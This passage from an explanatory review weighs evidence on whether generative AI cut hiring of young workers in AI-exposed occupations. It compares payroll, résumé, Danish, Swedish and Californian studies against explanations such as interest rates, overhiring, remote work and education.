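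The recent episode is still unusual. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods, but since 2022 their employment has held up or grown slightly. There has been no recession since then, yet young workers in exposed industries have lost as much ground as they would in one. Meng and Chen calculated the same figure for 30 periods that avoided the 2008–09 recession, and nearly all the results were between −8 and +8.

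Part of the gap may reflect broad differences between sectors. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure scores among industries in the same sector, about one shuffle in eight produced a gap at least as large as the real one. That fits the argument that finance, information and professional services had a bad few years for reasons other than AI. But Tucker found the link between exposure and weaker hiring of young workers across most sectors.

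Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to separate occupations in which people mostly have AI do the task from those in which it mostly helps them. Employment of young workers fell only in the first group, and the pattern weakened steadily with workers' age. There is no obvious reason for high interest rates to hit those occupations in particular. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison in a household survey and found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was imprecise. The two groups had also differed by a larger amount in 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI may not be the cause.

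### When the decline began

If AI caused the decline in hiring, the timing of the decline should match the spread of AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet have shown that job postings fell too early to match it. It is less clear when employment among young workers fell, because the date differs between datasets.

In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firm-time effects, which compare young people in different occupations at the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates force a software company to cut every occupation by a tenth, the cut doesn't affect this comparison. With these controls, the decline in AI-exposed occupations became significant only in 2024. They concluded that earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other factors.

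This concession makes the AI explanation more plausible in one respect, because by 2024 employers could buy AI tools built for business. It also means that much of the early drop, which made the original study famous, is poor evidence about AI.

The estimate from this method has also become smaller. In the August 2026 version, which uses an improved way of assigning occupations to workers, the decline within firms was about 7% for the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% for the next fifth. Under the study's original rules, which included only firms with enough young workers, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 5%, less than half its size in the first release, and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the most exposed occupations to have the largest decline, but the decline was larger in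 the next fifth.

Firm-time effects can also remove too little or too much. A company that cannot borrow may cancel a new product and stop recruiting junior programmers, while its accountants and caretakers stay. An effect of interest rates would then look like an effect of AI. If a company instead cuts all its departments equally to pay for data centres, the method leaves out job losses that AI caused.

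The timing differs in other data. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which weakens the AI explanation, since few firms could have put a chatbot to use within weeks. In the household survey that Meng and Chen used, the gap was only about 2% until June 2025 and then grew to about 12% over the following year. But the survey includes too few young workers in each occupation to reliably detect a gap of less than about 11% in the earlier period. The later gap shrank to 2% when Meng and Chen gave every occupation in every state equal weight.

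According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, the overall unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 reached a 54-year low of 5.5% in the spring of 2023, a year after job postings peaked. It had risen to 8.2% by December 2025. Interest rates or AI could explain these figures only if their effect on unemployment came after a long delay.

### Does AI's effect have to start with ChatGPT?

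Frank and colleagues argue that AI's effect need not date from ChatGPT's release. If they are right, a decline that began in 2024 is at least as strong evidence for AI's effect as one that began in 2022. Could the same reasoning support the claim that AI caused the decline that began before ChatGPT?

AI probably cannot explain why unemployment risk rose before ChatGPT's release. GitHub's Copilot came out earlier, but it helped only programmers, and the risk also rose early among office, legal and architecture staff. Frank and colleagues also followed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. That gap opened months before ChatGPT, so for AI to explain it, employers would have had to anticipate chatbots that the public had not yet heard of.

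The evidence on whether employers cut hiring after 2022 in anticipation of AI is mixed. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed employers what AI could do. The employers decided that it could automate more white-collar work than they had thought, but did not change their hiring plans. Axios, however, quotes an information technology firm that told the Boston Fed it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". This is only one firm, but a study of working software would miss hiring decisions like this one.

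The claim that AI began to affect hiring in November 2022 can be tested, and data from the early period largely contradict it. If the effect could have started in any year, almost any decline in jobs exposed to AI would fit the explanation, so the timing would no longer be useful evidence. Researchers would then have to compare employers that use AI with those that don't.

### The same dispute in Sweden

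Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so researchers there can also compare what happened after each date. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues analysed 4.6 million advertisements on the public employment service's website. Vacancies started to fall in April 2022 in occupations at every level of AI exposure. After the rate rise, they fell about 12% more in highly exposed occupations than in the rest. Any further drop after ChatGPT's release was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

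They attribute the general decline in vacancies mainly to interest rates. But they also found that an occupation's exposure to AI is unrelated to its sensitivity to interest rates, so a rate rise should not have hurt exposed occupations 12% more. Their measure of sensitivity may be poor, or something else, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, may have hit exposed occupations in the spring of 2022.

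The same researchers then used monthly tax records that list everyone on every employer's payroll. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. Workers aged 31 to 49 were almost unaffected. Most of the decline came from reduced hiring, and the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish law generally requires employers to dismiss their most recent hires first, so layoffs would have fallen heavily on the young.

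The Swedish figure is much smaller than the 19% headline figure but close to the 7% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now find within American firms for the most exposed fifth. It also covers the whole workforce instead of one payroll company's clients. The two Swedish results can both be true, because the advertisements show how many jobs employers offered, while the tax records show who held the jobs within each firm. But a closely related study in Finland found no comparable decline, and Lodefalk and colleagues could not explain the difference by the choice of exposure measure or by the mix of industries and occupations. The Finnish result counts against the idea that AI has this effect wherever employers can buy it.

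### Which parts of the dispute are settled

AI did not start the fall in vacancies, which began in the United States and Sweden in the spring of 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other forces contributed to the early losses. Iscenko and Curto Millet do not deny that young people are struggling to enter exposed occupations, and in the payroll, Census and Swedish records the shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring. A brief interest-rate shock in 2022 cannot explain why the gap in the United States was still growing in 2026.

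The cause of the continuing shortfall is unsettled. Neither side has used a good enough measure of how sensitive office jobs are to interest rates. Tucker's estimate that rates explain up to a quarter of the decline is the most direct available, but it covers only unexpected rate changes and only the period to mid-2025. The rest of the decline is not necessarily due to AI, because remote work and changes in graduates' education affected many of the same occupations.

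## Could overhiring, remote work or education explain the gap?

Besides interest rates, several other changes could explain the job losses among young people in occupations exposed to AI. Technology firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, the tax treatment of programmers' pay changed, many office workers kept working from home after the pandemic, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people who are now starting work. All of these could hurt beginners in office jobs more than their older colleagues, so the age pattern in the Stanford payroll records isn't enough to distinguish their effects from AI's. But the explanations differ in which jobs should suffer and when the losses should stop.

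### Overhiring and its correction

If overhiring explains the gap, the losses should be largest in the technology firms that grew fastest and should fade as headcount returns to its old trend.

Vacancies fit the first prediction. In June 2026, American advertisements for software developers were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs were back to about that level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed. Its *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) put advertisements for other technology jobs at least 30% below their pre-pandemic level. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the lab, attributed the weak hiring partly to overstaffing during the boom, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* reports that technology hired more frantically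 than any other industry in 2022 and cut back the hardest afterwards. Banking and finance had the second-largest boom.

The evidence supports the second prediction less well. Between February 2025 and June 2026, advertisements for software jobs rose by almost 15% while job advertisements overall fell by 7%, which could mark the end of a correction. But Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, reports that demand for engineers had stalled again by November. If the correction had finished, openings for beginners should have returned too, unless people hired in 2021 still fill those jobs.

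The rebound also doesn't fit well with a simple AI explanation. From 2022 to 2026, job advertisements fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last year of that period the same occupations generally recovered most, even though AI tools had improved.

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto tested whether growth in programming jobs had slowed only because of trends in the industries that employ programmers. They studied occupations that involve a lot of programming, which make up about 3.7% of American workers. Employment in these occupations has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but its growth rate has nearly halved, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. The slowdown remained when Crane and Soto controlled for industry trends, so it seems to have affected programmers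 in particular. That counts against a general correction at technology firms, which would also have affected their recruiters and sales staff. It doesn't rule out that firms in many industries had hired too many programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used a simpler test. Among firms with payroll records since 2021, they found a 19.3-point gap in young people's employment between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations. The gap was 19.0 points when they left out computer occupations and 16.6 points when they instead left out technology firms, so most of it lies outside the technology industry.

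That does not fully rule out overhiring, because the hiring boom reached beyond technology. From 2022 to 2024 the gap in the payroll records was 23 points in professional services, information and finance, but 4 to 11 points in other parts of the economy. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations also fell by about 21% in the western states, against 7% in the South. A boom and bust in white-collar hiring would produce this pattern, but so would AI, since these industries do the most office work.

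Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point to the timing. Compared with the least exposed occupations, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points during the pandemic and lost that gain by November 2022. A correction for overhiring should have stopped there, but the most exposed occupations fell about 17 points further. The early peak weakens this argument. It came in mid-2020, before the technology hiring boom, and much of the gain probably came from lockdowns, which put cooks and cleaners out of work while office staff kept their jobs.

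Firms could also still be correcting for overhiring after their number of young staff has returned to normal. Someone hired at 23 in 2021 was about 28 in 2026, so a firm could still be overstaffed while having few people under 26. In that case we would expect exposed occupations to have unusually many workers aged 26 to 30. Instead, this group fell 5 to 7 points behind the same age group in the least exposed occupations. Overhiring probably explains much of the slump in software vacancies, but it is a poor explanation for most of the gap.

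### The tax change

Section 174, the rule that made firms spread the deduction for programmers' pay over five years, should have hurt programmers and the firms that employ them. It would not explain why a hospital hired fewer young bookkeepers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in a footnote that their results excluding computer occupations and technology firms count against this explanation.

The timing also counts against the tax explanation. The gap kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, and software vacancies had begun to recover months earlier.

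However, the payroll data are a poor way to find the firms hit hardest. A large company could pay the higher tax bill, while a small software firm with little cash might have had to dismiss people or close. The Stanford sample includes few firms with under ten employees, and the main analysis covers only firms that stayed in the records throughout. So the rule could have put many programmers out of work without explaining much of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured.

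### Why remote work could hurt beginners

The strongest challenge to the AI explanation is *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which argues that studies of AI exposure have partly measured the effect of working from home. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, and managers who cannot see them have to spend more time checking their work. In one study the paper cites, software engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18.3% more feedback, and the youngest benefited most.

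Lambert and Schindler put this into a model of hiring. Slightly simplified, the value of a junior employee to a firm is

J = (s + pS) ÷ (r + p + q)

where s is what the junior produces in a year minus pay and the cost of senior colleagues' time, S is the value of a senior employee, p is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, q is the rate at which they leave, and r is the interest rate.

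Suppose a junior produces $70,000 a year, earns $55,000 and takes up $10,000 of senior colleagues' time, so s is $5,000. If S is $100,000, p is 0.25, q is 0.2 and r is 0.05, then J is $30,000 ÷ 0.5, or $60,000. Suppose working from home then raises the cost of supervision to $15,000 and slows learning, so that p falls to 0.2. J becomes $20,000 ÷ 0.45, or about $44,000. The junior's value to the firm has fallen by about a quarter, even though software has taken over none of the work.

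### What happens when both causes are in the equation

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires began falling in late 2022 and ended up roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

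They scored each occupation's exposure to AI with Eloundou and colleagues' measure, and its exposure to remote work by the share of job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some work from home. The two rankings are very similar, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean they were identical). Management consultants are near the top of both and roofers near the bottom. Remote work is therefore a possible confounder.

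The table shows how much the junior share of hires changed, in percentage points, for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of exposure. "Alone" means the equation contained only that cause, and "together" means it contained both. The last row comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who copied the method as closely as their payroll records allowed.

| Data | AI alone | AI together | Remote work alone | Remote work together |
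|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Résumés, by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Payroll records, 2025 against 2019 | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

When the equation includes both AI and remote work, the AI effect in the résumé data shrinks by about 70%, from −1.34 to −0.41, and is no longer statistically significant, while the remote-work effect hardly changes. In job advertisements, AI's effect on the share asking for three years' experience or less disappears almost entirely. The résumé estimate of −0.41 has a standard error of 0.36, so the data are compatible with an AI effect anywhere from about −1.1 to +0.3. That range excludes the original −1.34 but not a smaller AI effect.

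To test their result, Lambert and Schindler dropped each of 18 broad occupational groups in turn, including computing, and the remote-work effect remained each time. They also found that firms that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced their junior share by about 1 to 1.3 points more than other firms with similar exposure. Finally, they simulated data in which AI caused the whole decline but half of its exposure score was noise. In these simulations, they wrongly attributed the decline to remote work less than 5% of the time.

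That simulation covers only random errors. If the AI scores, which date from 2023, are systematically too low for some kinds of office work, the estimated effect of remote work could still include part of AI's effect. Lambert and Schindler also had no measure of which firms actually used AI, so their test of actual behaviour covers only remote work. Working from home became common in 2020, more than two years before the sharp break in junior hiring. They suggest that firms changed their hiring only once temporary remote-work arrangements had become permanent, which is plausible but hard to check.

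### Why the Stanford result is different

Controlling for remote work makes little difference in the Stanford study. The gap narrows from 19.3 to 18.5 points among firms with records since 2021, and from 17.9 to 15.2 points among those with records since 2018. As the bottom row of the table shows, nearly the same equation links the gap to AI in the payroll records but to remote work in the résumé data.

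One reason may be that the two studies define "junior" differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues go by age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority level that the data company Revelio Labs infers from a person's job title and earlier jobs. If a bank stops hiring 22-year-old graduates and instead hires 25-year-olds with three years' experience, the junior share may fall when measured by seniority but stay the same when measured by age.

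The samples also differ. The Stanford data include everyone on the payroll of the firms they cover, while résumé data include only people who post a résumé online, which office professionals probably do more often than receptionists. Researchers can separate the effects of AI and remote work only by using occupations with high exposure to one and low exposure to the other. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are highly exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. Therapists, some social workers and lawyers can work from home but have fairly low AI exposure. Résumé data probably contain too few workers in the first group, and Lambert and Schindler left out community and social services, which include therapists and social workers. Differences between the countries are a less likely reason, since the remote-work effect on hiring also appears in their American data alone.

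With both causes in the equation, the payroll version's AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59 compared with 2019, a statistically significant difference. Generative AI can't have caused a difference between those two years, so part of the −1.52 for 2025 may be ordinary variation between years.

Neither study settles the matter. The Stanford gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as those of clerks and tellers, and this is the best evidence against the claim that remote work explains everything. Remote work may still explain part of the decline in professional jobs. Remote work and AI adoption may also be connected, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

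### Education

Occupations more exposed to AI need more schooling, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. Any trouble that affected graduates after 2022 would therefore look like an effect of AI. For example, the pandemic closed schools and campuses and may have left new graduates less well prepared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for education by comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates. This was the only control that shrank the gap much, halving it in one sample and cutting it by more than two-thirds in the other.

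Whether that weakens the AI explanation depends on why education matters. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, such as the rules of accounting or the syntax of a programming language. A high share of graduates may therefore be a second measure of exposure to AI. If so, controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to find.

Suppose AI cut young people's employment by 20% in every graduate occupation and had no effect elsewhere. A comparison of graduate occupations with one another would find no difference between them, and AI would wrongly appear harmless. If poor schooling had caused the same 20% loss and AI had done nothing, the comparison would give the same result, this time correctly. The regression can't distinguish the two cases.

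In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and AI exposure made little difference. This is consistent with a problem with graduates, or with an AI effect that reaches nearly all graduate work. In occupations where at most 30% have degrees, employment of workers up to the age of 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which poor preparation at college can't easily explain.

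The schooling explanation also predicts that the losses should follow the same people as they age, whereas losses caused by AI's effect on beginners' tasks should stay in the same age group. It is too early to tell which pattern holds, because many people who were 26 to 30 in 2026 had nearly finished their education when the pandemic began.

### All the controls together

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran the comparison controlling for interest rates, education and remote work together. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with standard errors in brackets.

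| Controls | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Education | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, education and remote work | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

The −5.1 in the last row has a 95% confidence interval of about −20 to +10 (1.96 standard errors, or 14.7 points, either side). The interval includes zero, so the other causes could explain the whole gap. It also includes −17.9 and −19.3, the gaps without any controls, so the other causes could explain none of it. The sample that begins in 2018 gives a range of about −19 to +3, which is consistent with both possibilities.

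It is an overstatement to say that the AI effect "disappears" with full controls, because an effect that the data can't distinguish from zero may still be large. It is also incomplete to say only that the 19% gap survives checks for technology firms, interest rates and remote work, since there is another check that it does not clearly survive.

Adding the controls raises the standard error from 3.3 to 7.5 because they overlap so much with AI exposure. Among occupations that are alike in education, remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, few differ much in exposure. Millions more payroll records wouldn't help, because the comparison is between occupations and there are only about 620 of them. Getting the standard error back to 3.3 would take roughly five times as many occupations.

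The causes may become easier to tell apart with time than with more data. Firms will eventually work off their overhiring, and remote jobs were already at a record low among the technology openings that Rachitsky tracked in November 2026. If remote work is the main cause, the hiring of beginners should recover as firms bring staff back to the office. If the gap keeps widening as staff return, remote work becomes a less likely explanation and AI a more likely one.

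## Do firms that use AI cut more jobs, and do national figures show it?

Comparing occupations makes it hard to isolate AI's effect, because the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to need a degree and allow work from home. Researchers can compare firms instead. Two accounting firms can employ the same kinds of people while only one has built AI into its work, and if AI replaces accountants, that firm should need fewer of them. A growing number of researchers therefore study adoption, or actual use of AI, rather than exposure.

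### Why comparing firms is harder than it sounds

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a promising way to identify causes, but they also cite a 2026 working paper that lists four difficulties. Bharat Chandar, one of those colleagues, wrote it with Bouke Klein Teeselink.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so a comparison of job changes at firms that use it and firms that don't can be biased in either direction. A profitable firm with plans to expand can afford new software and would have hired more people anyway. A firm with falling sales may buy the same software to save money and would have cut jobs anyway.

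Records of which firms use AI are poor. Staff use chatbots without telling their managers, and firms buy licences that nobody uses. Suppose AI lowers employment by 10% at firms that use it, but half of the firms a researcher counts as non-users are using it too. Employment at the supposed non-users then falls by 5% on average, so the researcher finds a difference of only 5 points instead of 10.

Firms may also reduce staff before they adopt AI. If a bank stops recruiting analysts in 2023 because it expects to install AI in 2024, a comparison of its staff before and after the installation leaves out much of the loss.

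Adopting AI also affects a firm's rivals. If two firms have 100 staff each and one adopts AI, lowers its prices and takes customers from the other, the adopter might grow to 105 staff while its rival shrinks to 85. Together the firms would have lost ten jobs, but comparing them would make AI look good for workers, because the adopter would have 24% more staff than its rival.

For these reasons, some researchers continue to measure exposure rather than adoption. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) point out in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that AI developers decide what the technology can do, whereas adoption depends on the firms and workers whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

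### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

The most detailed adoption study comes from Denmark, where the statistics office can send a survey to every resident's digital mailbox and link the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, customer support staff and teachers. In their latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded.

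By then, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one, and 28% used one every day.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after the technology arrived. They found no difference in pay or recorded hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not change their hiring or shed staff differently from the rest, and the same was true for workers early in their careers.

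In Denmark, as in the Stanford study, employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen. But workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots did not drive the fall. If AI were taking over beginners' work, we would expect larger losses at those workplaces.

Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking the AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

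The Danish result is good evidence that encouraging chatbot use did not reduce employment in the first two years, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect at all. Because 40% of workers used chatbots even where employers did not encourage them, the study compares more use with less use. It would also find no difference between adopters and non-adopters if every employer in an occupation slowed its hiring because it expected AI to improve. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use at work.

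### American firms that recruit for AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reach the opposite result with a stricter definition of adoption. In a version from May 2026, they use online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These are only 3.7% of the firms, but they are large and account for about 16% of the positions in the data.

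From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms. It began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Junior employment fell because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Juniors at these firms also became less likely to leave, but hiring dropped by much more.

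Hosseini and Lichtinger tested several other explanations. They compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, and still found a fall of roughly 9%. They also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms suffer more than juniors elsewhere when interest rates change unexpectedly. After 2023, adopters increasingly left tasks that AI handles well out of their advertisements for juniors but not for seniors, which high interest rates would not obviously cause.

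The comparison does not rule out a cause that harms a firm's junior staff but not its experienced staff. Remote work could be one. Lambert and Schindler, who also used résumé data from Revelio Labs, found that remote work accounted for most of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for differences between industries in how juniors fare, but a large firm that hires AI specialists may also differ from competitors in the same industry in how many people it lets work from home.

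The decline in junior employment began within months of ChatGPT's release, when software is unlikely to have taken over much work, and Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation. But in their data, junior employment did not change significantly in the two years before a firm first advertised for an integrator, and it started to fall about two quarters after. That looks more like an effect of adoption than of expectations, unless firms tended to change their hiring plans and advertise for an integrator at about the same time.

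Even if AI caused the whole 9% loss of junior jobs at adopting firms, the national effect would be small. If those firms employ 16% of juniors, the same as their share of all staff, the loss comes to about 1.4% of junior positions in the data (9% of 16%). Other firms may also have hired some of the people affected.

The depth of AI adoption may explain more of the difference between the Danish and American results than the end date of the Danish records does. The end date cannot be the whole reason, because the American gap had already reached 9% by about the middle of 2024. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey that asked businesses separately about AI in the firm's functions, such as marketing or accounting, and in workers' individual tasks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers,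 used AI in at least one function.

Bonney and colleagues found that, when both kinds of AI use were considered together, employment tended to decline at firms that had put AI into their functions and invested in it, but not at firms where workers only used it for tasks. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot, as the Danish employers did, is closer to task use, while hiring an integrator is closer to putting AI into the firm's functions. This comparison is imperfect, because the Danish result also held where employers had paid for their own chatbots and training.

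A link between AI investment and shrinking employment does not show which caused which, because a firm already cutting costs may buy AI as part of that plan. Only 2% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment, while 66% said they used it to help with tasks. The 2% figure is consistent with what executives told Yotzov and colleagues.

The Stanford payroll records do not identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead, ranking them by how much their workforce uses the chatbot Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and least in the states with the lightest. This pattern would be expected if AI were the cause, but people in states with many technology firms probably use Claude more, and those states also had the largest hiring boom to reverse.

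### Layoffs in California

Unemployment insurance claims track layoffs without relying on what employers say. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, work with the state agency that handles the claims. Claimants pick their last occupation from a list, so the researchers can give each claim an AI exposure score. They put the top quarter of scores in a high-exposure group.

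Claims from the high-exposure group had not surged by May 2026. They made up 30.3% of all claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% from 2017 to 2019, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase from the pre-pandemic period. Office workers do claim, even though the benefit is at most $450 a week, so a failure to claim does not explain the absence of a surge. Nearly a third of claims come from highly exposed occupations, and almost half of those claimants have at least a bachelor's degree.

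Claims rose among particular groups, though the state total does not show it. Claims by college graduates from highly exposed occupations increased after ChatGPT's release and were still above their 2019 and early 2020 level in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were high in the information industry and in professional services. Hyman and colleagues mention the end of the technology hiring boom as another possible cause, but find it hard to name alternatives to AI for a pattern that lasted into 2025 and 2026. Interest rates are one alternative, though, since they remained well above their 2021 level.

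The researchers also checked whether their method would detect AI layoffs. They took six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025 and looked for claims after the planned dates. About 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks, according to TechInformed. Large layoffs therefore turn up in the claims, but this doesn't show that AI caused them, because the researchers picked the six cases from the employers' own announcements, some of which may have been AI washing.

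### What German managers say they would do

None of these studies shows what managers consider when choosing between a recruit and software. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tried to find out with an experiment in mid-2026, mostly among heads of German firms. They asked managers at 1,435 firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that beginners usually do. A random half of the questionnaires described standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research. The other half described tasks that need judgement and knowledge of the context, such as handling complicated customer enquiries.

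The managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks, slightly in favour of AI, and about half a point lower for complex tasks. Each manager received a randomly chosen description, so the difference must come from the kind of task. A junior job is therefore probably more secure if it involves more judgement.

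Of the same managers, 31% expected AI to lead them to hire fewer beginners over the next two years, and 5.5% expected it to lead them to hire more. For experienced staff, the shares were 25% and 10%. Most expected no change for either group. These are forecasts and hypothetical choices, and firms have previously expected to make more AI job cuts than they actually made.

### Hiring or layoffs?

The studies look less contradictory once one separates what happened to hiring from what happened to people who already had jobs.

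| Study | Sign of AI | Hiring | Departures or layoffs | Data up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | No difference | No difference | December 2024 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firm recruits an AI integrator | Much lower for juniors | Lower for juniors | Early 2025 |
| Hyman and colleagues | Exposure of last job | Not measured | No rise statewide, higher among exposed graduates | May 2026 |
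| Rost and Stephany | Manager's expectations | Lower, mostly for beginners | Not measured | August 2026 |

The table omits Bonney and colleagues' study because its employment result combines hiring and departures. None of the studies finds a general wave of layoffs, but their results on hiring differ. Among firms that went furthest in adopting AI, the American ones hired fewer juniors and the Danish ones did not. The main evidence of extra layoffs comes from California's graduates, but it is based on exposure to AI, so it has the same confounders as the Stanford gap.

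### How fast is the mix of jobs changing?

If AI were removing large numbers of jobs in some occupations, the country's mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) using a dissimilarity index, which adds up how much each occupation's share of employment has changed since a starting date and divides the total by two.

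If clerks fall from 50% of workers to 45%, nurses rise from 30% to 33% and builders rise from 20% to 22%, the changes add up to 10 percentage points and the index is half that, 5%. To restore the old mix, 5% of workers would have to switch occupations.

The Budget Lab started the index in November 2022 for AI, in 1984 for computers and in 1996 for the internet, and compared the three paths month by month. The mix was changing slightly faster in the AI period, by about one percentage point compared with the internet period. Some of the change had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

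The comparison is good at ruling out a sudden upheaval, but one point of the index still represents about 1.6 million workers. The index also counts changes whatever their cause, including the need for more nurses as the population ages. It misses a shift from younger to older workers within an occupation. If an insurer employs 100 claims handlers before and after adopting AI, but has replaced its 20 trainees with people in their forties, the index does not change.

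The Budget Lab's update with data for January and February 2026 again showed no national link between AI exposure and unemployment, as Hyman and colleagues note. In 2026 the Budget Lab also compared employment in exposed occupations with a weighted group of other occupations and found no clear decline.

In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) use surveys of how people spend their time to calculate how much job loss such a result could hide. American workers used generative AI for between 4.1% and 6.3% of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. Each hour of use saved them about 0.36 of an hour, or 22 minutes.

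If employers turned all of that saved time into fewer jobs, an occupation that did 20% of its work with AI would lose about 7% of its jobs. Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with the same government survey and found that the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 7.5%, and also with no loss. The exact upper limit is uncertain because the calculation assumes that people use AI most in the occupations with the highest exposure scores, and because the researchers made several choices after seeing the results.

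Still, the exercise shows why a "no effect" finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Workers across the economy report saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, which would equal 2 to 3.5 million jobs if employers cut staff to match. The Danish survey suggests that they mostly have not. But workers' reports leave out software that answers customers without any worker involved.

### Flat totals and fewer young people

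Dominski and colleagues looked for changes that national totals could hide, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. They had three language models rate tasks in nearly 900 occupations at four stages of AI: before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Because an occupation's score could change from one stage to the next, they could check whether jobs disappeared where AI's abilities grew most.

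Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, total employment in occupations more exposed to AI did not fall relative to other occupations, and unemployment did not rise. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computing job. The estimate was only 3% to 5% for three-year periods ending in 2025, and the same calculation for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern.

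Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, so the fall is probably because fewer young people entered them. Workers aged 30 to 49 with degrees gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

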